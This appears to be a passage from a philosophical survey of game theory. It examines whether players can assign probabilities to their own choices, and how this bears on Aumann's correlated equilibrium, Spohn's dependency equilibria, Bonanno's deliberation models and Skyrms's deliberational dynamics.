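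The proof begins with a hypothetical case in which the players have lost all their private information. The first condition implies that they then have the same probabilities. Restoring the information to one player at a time changes each player's probabilities only by conditioning, so the players' final beliefs come from a single prior.

Hédoin objects that the first condition restates the common prior assumption, and that the proof will persuade only people who already accept that assumption. The proof does show what the assumption implies about players who never went through a prior stage, but Hédoin is right that it gives these players no new reason to meet the condition.

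Aumann's reply avoids Levi's objection to the common prior. If the prior stage is hypothetical, Row need not ever have assigned a probability to an action he was choosing. But Aumann can then no longer claim, as he did in 1987, that common knowledge of rationality "by itself, is enough" to produce a correlated equilibrium. The players in the zero-sum game have coherent beliefs, condition on what they learn and maximise expected utility in every state. They fail only a requirement about what they would have believed without their private information, and Savage's theory contains no such requirement. Aumann thought it "just possible" that Savage would have welcomed one.

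Aumann had defended the common prior partly by contrasting probabilities with tastes. He observed that people can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what their tastes should be. The contrast is weaker when the probability concerns a player's own action. Column could use an expert's estimate that Row will play top with probability 2/3, but on Levi's view Row has no use for it while deciding what to play.

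### Deriving the distribution from bets or shared reasoning

In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, published seven years before Levi's chapter, Nau and McCardle (1990) derived correlated equilibrium without assuming a prior. They were responding to Kadane and Larkey. Their method extends an idea of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who considered a person's bets coherent if no combination of them guarantees that the person loses.

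Nau and McCardle imagine an observer who bets with the players. If Row plays middle when he could have played top, they infer that he would accept a bet that pays him the payoff from middle minus the payoff from top, and that counts only if he plays middle. In the zero-sum game it pays him 9 − 2 = 7 if Column plays centre, and costs him 9 + 2 = 11 if Column plays right. Row expects to gain (2/3) · 7 − (1/3) · 11 = 1. Suppose the observer also makes the corresponding bets with Row for bottom against top, and with Column for centre against left and right against left.

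| | Row's bet pays | Column's bet pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Middle, centre** | 7 | −11 | −4 |
| **Middle, right** | −11 | 7 | −4 |
| **Bottom, centre** | −11 | 7 | −4 |
| **Bottom, right** | 7 | −11 | −4 |

Each player expects to gain 1, but together they lose 4 in each of these outcomes. If they play (top, left), no bet counts, so no money changes hands. In the four remaining outcomes, the observer wins 1 or 3. She therefore has an arbitrage, a chance of profit with no risk of loss.

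An outcome is "jointly coherent" if no set of such bets wins the observer money at that outcome without risking a loss at another. Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Players who avoid arbitrage against the group therefore act as if they shared a prior, which Nau and McCardle derive instead of assuming.

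These players do not need to assign probabilities to their own actions, which appear only as conditions on bets about what the others will do. The strong thesis permits such conditional probabilities. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, adds that players will not want to bet unconditionally on their own moves, because these bets might reveal their intentions and others would hesitate to accept them. Either reason excludes such bets from the model, though Nau's is strategic and Levi's concerns deliberation.

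This approach is weak because it requires the players to protect the group. In the zero-sum game, Row has no reason to refuse his bet, since he expects to win it and expects Column to lose. Only the pair is certain to lose, and neither player is choosing for the pair. Nau and McCardle also consider a weaker condition, that each player avoids certain losses of his own and that this is common knowledge. It yields only equilibria in which the players' priors may differ. They recognise that the step from this condition to joint coherence produces the common prior, so a player who saw no reason to accept a common prior could reject that step too.

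Their result also constrains a single play of the game less than Aumann's theorem might suggest. In chicken, the collision at (bottom, right) is jointly coherent, because a correlated equilibrium can give it a probability of up to 1/5. Two players who were each confident that the other would be cautious could collide without exposing themselves to arbitrage.

Hédoin proposes replacing the common prior with "symmetric reasoning", which he develops from David Lewis's theory of convention. Suppose several drivers see a traffic light. Each takes it as a sign that the others have seen it too and of what everyone will do. If they all draw inferences in the same way, and each believes that the others do, they arrive at a common belief about how everyone will act. Hédoin argues that when such players maximise expected utility, a theorist can represent them with a common prior, even though none of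 them began with prior beliefs about anyone's actions.

This would not satisfy Levi as it stands. Each driver forms a belief about what everyone will do, including himself, and his belief about his own action is a self-probability even though it is not a prior. Restricting each driver's inference to the other drivers would avoid the problem, but Hédoin's theorem does not include that restriction. Hédoin accepts that symmetric reasoning is a strong assumption that needs empirical support, and suggests that belonging to the same community may explain why people sometimes reason alike.

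## Modelling players who reason about one another without predicting themselves

To predict what Column will do, Row has to consider what Column expects him to do. In chicken, Column plays left because he thinks Row is equally likely to play top or bottom, and Row needs to know this. But if Row accepted Column's estimate as correct, he would assign probability 1/2 to each of his own actions, which the strong thesis rules out. A model that meets Levi's objection must therefore let Row reason about Column's predictions without sharing them.

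### Believing that everyone else is rational

Aumann's common knowledge of rationality, and the weaker assumption of common belief in it, both require each player to believe that he himself is rational. The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 2000 that players don't need to believe this of themselves. Rabinowicz develops the idea as "mutual belief in rationality". For Row and Column, its first two levels are:

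1. Row believes that Column is rational, and Column believes that Row is rational.
2. Row believes that both statements in level 1 are true, and so does Column.

At each further level, both players believe that the previous level holds. Schick's own version leaves out what players believe about their own beliefs, but the two versions coincide if anyone who believes something also believes that he believes it.

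Row believes that Column believes Row is rational, but Row never has to believe it himself, because Column could be wrong. This would change if the players had knowledge instead of beliefs. Only truths can be known, so if Row knew that Column knew Row to be rational, Row would know it too.

A small game shows how Row can use both levels.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
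| **Middle** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 9 |

Bottom always gives Row a payoff 1 lower than top does, so a rational Row would not play it. Column should play right if he thinks the probability of bottom is above 1/10, and left if he thinks it is lower. Given level 2, Row believes that Column thinks Row is rational, so Row infers that Column does not expect bottom. Given level 1, Row believes that Column is rational, so Row infers that Column will play left. Row's best action is then middle. Row has worked out what he should do without assuming that he will do it, so bottom remains a serious possibility for him, as the weak thesis requires.

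Mutual belief therefore preserves the standard method of repeatedly eliminating actions that no rational player would choose given the actions that remain. In a two-player game, the surviving actions are "rationalizable", meaning that each is a best reply to some belief about the other player's surviving actions. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and correlated equilibria*, showed that rationalizability is equivalent to a slightly stronger form of subjective correlated equilibrium, in which players also choose optimally in cells to which they gave a prior probability of 0.

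This is roughly what remains of Aumann's theorem without a common prior. It rules out nothing in chicken, where each action is the best reply to one of the other player's actions. It also rules out nothing in the zero-sum game in which both players expect to win 3. Schick and Rabinowicz's repair removes the conflict with the weak thesis but does not give Aumann the common distribution he needs.

### Predicting one's own later moves

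Schick wanted to extend the weak thesis to future choices, since a person can already agonise over a decision he will make next week. Rabinowicz replies with a game in which two players, X and Y, move in turn:

- X can stop, which gives each player 9, or continue.
- If X continues, Y can stop, which gives each player 0, or continue.
- If Y continues, X moves again. Stopping now gives each player 0, and continuing gives each player 10.

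The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last move. X would continue there, because 10 is more than 0. Y, expecting this, would continue as well, so X should continue at the start.

This reasoning requires X to predict her own last move. Suppose she is sure that Y will continue and assigns probability q to continuing at her last move. Continuing now is worth 10q to her, so it beats the safe 9 only if q is above 0.9. If she could not predict her last move at all, she could not compare her options at her first move.

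Levi's version of the thesis avoids this problem because he allows that people can predict their later choices. Mutual belief in rationality must then also include X's expectation that she will be rational at her later moves.

Rabinowicz mentions a case in which someone cannot predict his future choice without also predicting his present one. An absent-minded driver may pass several similar exits and cannot tell which one he has reached. To decide whether to turn off, he has to estimate what he would do at a later exit. But he knows that he would reason the same way there, so his estimate also applies to the choice he is making now. The strong thesis rules out this estimate, although he seems to need it.

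### Beliefs about what follows each action

Giacomo Bonanno, an economist at the University of California, Davis, built Levi's view into a formal model of games in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (2018). The model covers games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. The player whose turn it is has a belief about what would follow each of her available actions, but no belief about which action she will take.

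At the start of the three-move game, for example, X might consider two courses of play possible, one in which she stops at once and one in which everyone continues. She therefore expects 9 from stopping and 10 from continuing. Bonanno requires every action open to her to occur in at least one course of play she considers possible. This is Levi's weak thesis, stated as a condition on the model. The strong thesis also holds, because the beliefs are sets of possible courses of play without probabilities.

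Each state of the model specifies what X does, so a theorist can compare her choice with the beliefs she had before making it. She is irrational if she believes that another action would certainly have given her more. Given the beliefs just described, she is rational if she continues and irrational if she stops. In Aumann's model, by contrast, Row is already certain that he will play top, so to evaluate bottom he must imagine taking an action he is certain he will not take.

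The first of Bonanno's two results concerns games in which no player moves more than once in any course of play. If every player who gets to move is rational, has no false beliefs, and is certain what would follow each of her actions, then the players do what they would do in some Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises can arise in this way. The restriction to one move per player is necessary because a player who takes her own later move as fixed may miss a gain from changing her current and later moves together.

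The second result covers backward induction and has no such restriction. It adds the condition that, whatever the first player does, she expects whoever moves next to satisfy the same three requirements and to expect the same of whoever moves after that. In the three-move game, both players then continue to the end. Without the added condition, X could stop at once because she expected Y to stop, and this outcome is also a Nash equilibrium.

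Bonanno points out that under these conditions a player can believe that she will be rational later without knowing that she is rational now. He cites the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who treats a person's future decision as the decision of a different agent.

These results show that players can reach a familiar solution by reasoning, without predicting their present choices. The results do not extend to Aumann's theorem, in which players act at the same time on private information and need probabilities for what the others will do.

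### Dependency equilibria

In chicken, Row could have a belief about what Column would do for each of Row's two actions. It is not obvious that the two beliefs should be the same, but most game theorists assume that they should, because neither player can see or influence the other's choice. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, states this assumption as an explicit condition on beliefs and asks whether rationality requires it.

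Spohn proposed a solution concept, dependency equilibrium, that would make it rational to cooperate in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma (*Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, 2003; *Dependency Equilibria*, 2007). In a dependency equilibrium, a player evaluates each action using his probabilities for the others' actions, conditional on his taking that action. Every action with positive probability in the equilibrium must do at least as well by this standard as any alternative.

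In the notation used earlier for correlated equilibrium, let p(k | j) be the probability that Column plays k given that Row plays j. For every action j that Row plays with positive probability and every alternative q, the two concepts require:

- Correlated equilibrium: Σₖ p(k | j) · h(j, k) ≥ Σₖ p(k | j) · h(q, k)
- Dependency equilibrium: Σₖ p(k | j) · h(j, k) ≥ Σₖ p(k | q) · h(q, k)

The only difference is on the right-hand side. Aumann's Row keeps the same beliefs about Column when he considers switching to q, while Spohn's Row changes them. (If q has probability 0, Spohn defines p(k | q) by a limit.)

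Aumann's distribution for chicken passes the first test but not the second. Given that Row plays top, left and right are equally likely, so top is worth 4, and switching to bottom with those beliefs would be worth 3.5. Given that Row plays bottom, left is certain, so bottom is worth 7. By Spohn's standard, Row should never play top, because 7 is more than 4.

A dependency equilibrium can also fail to be a correlated equilibrium. Suppose each player believes that the other will almost certainly match him, cautious with cautious and bold with bold. Row then expects about 6 from top and 0 from bottom, so (top, left) is a dependency equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because if Row were sure that Column would play left, he would switch to bottom and get 7. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma works the same way. With the payoffs Bonanno uses, a player who expects to be matched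 expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

These calculations use only conditional probabilities, so Row can make them without violating the strong thesis, as long as he does not also adopt Column's conditional probabilities for top.

### Learning from a signal and learning from one's own choice

The figure of 7 is misleading if Row has received a signal. Once a mediator has told him to play top, he learns nothing more about Column from his own decision to obey or disobey, so he can still expect only 3.5 from playing bottom.

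This favours Aumann's comparison over Spohn's whenever the signal differs from the choice. It also helps with Levi's objection, because Row can assign a probability to hearing "top" without assigning one to playing it. But in Aumann's proof that every correlated equilibrium can arise from rational play, each player's private information is his own action, so Row would have to learn his choice before making it.

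Spohn's comparison is more plausible when there is no separate signal. He suggests that Row's and Column's choices might have a common cause, such as similar characters, and does not claim that Row's choice influences Column's. Bonanno observes that game theorists already accept such reasoning about other people. In one of Aumann's examples, a third player expects two others to act alike because they went to the same business school, although neither influences the other. Bonanno concludes that a player's belief that his opponent will match him may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational.

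The example supports the belief better than it supports the way Spohn's players use it. The third player only predicts what the others will do, whereas Row chooses his own action, and changing it does not change the education or character he shares with Column. Causal decision theorists and their opponents disagree in Newcomb's problem about whether such a correlation should still count in favour of an action. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* uses the concept partly to explain experimental behaviour that appears to depart from equilibrium, which does not require the players' reasoning to be correct.

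### Whether a common prior rules out independent choices

Frahm argued in 2015 that a common prior is incompatible with "strategic independence", which holds when no player's choice of strategy depends on another's. Strategic independence differs from statistical independence. In chicken, the players' actions are correlated because their signals are correlated, but each player could still decide on his own how to respond to his signal.

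In a later version, *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* (2016), Frahm instead blamed the players' knowledge of each other's strategies. He calls a player "cognizant" if that player would know the other's strategy whatever it was. For example, two prisoners might agree on their testimony in front of a shared lawyer. If one switches from denying the crime to confessing, the other sees this and can switch too. Neither can gain by betraying the other, so Frahm expects both to deny. He thinks Aumann's players are also cognizant, because anyone who learned the state of the world would know what every player does.

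This does not follow. Column may know that Row plays top in states B and C and still be unable to detect a secret switch to bottom. Frahm himself distinguishes a correct belief about the strategy an opponent is using from the ability to track any strategy the opponent might have used, and Aumann's model requires only the correct belief. Frahm also shows that players who choose independently will reach a correlated equilibrium if they are rational, share a prior and are right about one another's strategies. This undercuts his earlier claim that a common prior rules out independent choices.

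Frahm's paper contains a more useful response to Levi. It interprets players as choosing strategies and nature as choosing the state, so players deliberate about their strategies and predict the state. Before Row learns his cell, he can compare Aumann's policy for responding to it, which is worth 5, with the three alternatives. For this he needs to assign the cell {B, C} a probability of 2/3, but he does not need to assign probabilities to his own choice of policy.

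Frahm's interpretation requires states that describe the players' signals but not their actions, whereas Aumann's definition of a state includes actions. It also requires the players to be right about one another's policies. The interpretation therefore brings back the circularity that Aumann found in Nash equilibrium, but for policies instead of single actions.

### Letting players revise their self-probabilities

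In the 1980s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms took the opposite approach to Levi's. In his theory of deliberational dynamics, players start with probabilities for their own actions and revise them as they deliberate. All players know everyone's starting probabilities and the revision rule, so each can work out how the others will deliberate. The process ends when no one has reason to revise further.

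Suppose that in chicken Row starts with probability 0.9 of playing top and Column with probability 0.9 of playing left. Row calculates that top is worth 5.6 and bottom 6.3, so he lowers his probability of top a little. Column does the same with left. If both move in equally small steps, they settle at 2/3, where each action is worth 4⅔. This is the Nash equilibrium in which both players randomise. If Column starts at 0.6 instead, Row calculates that top is worth 4.4 and bottom 4.2. He raises his probability of top while Column lowers the probability of left, and they end at (top, right).

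Rabinowicz counts this kind of feedback as a reason to reject the strong thesis. In his example, Death is a reliable predictor who waits for a man in one of two places. As the man leans towards one place, he grows more confident that Death is waiting there, which makes the other place look safer. His changing self-probabilities explain why he cannot settle. In a game, the other player can be the predictor, since any change in Row's inclination changes Column's expectations and therefore Column's own inclination.

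Levi could reply that Row's 0.9 measures how strongly he is inclined towards top, and that only Column needs to treat it as a prediction. Row's comparison of 5.6 with 6.3 depends only on the probability of left. But Skyrms's players share all the evidence that bears on their choices. Row knows that Column has used it to arrive at 0.9, and he knows of no mistake in Column's reasoning. Under the strong thesis, he must still refuse to adopt 0.9 as his own probability while he deliberates.
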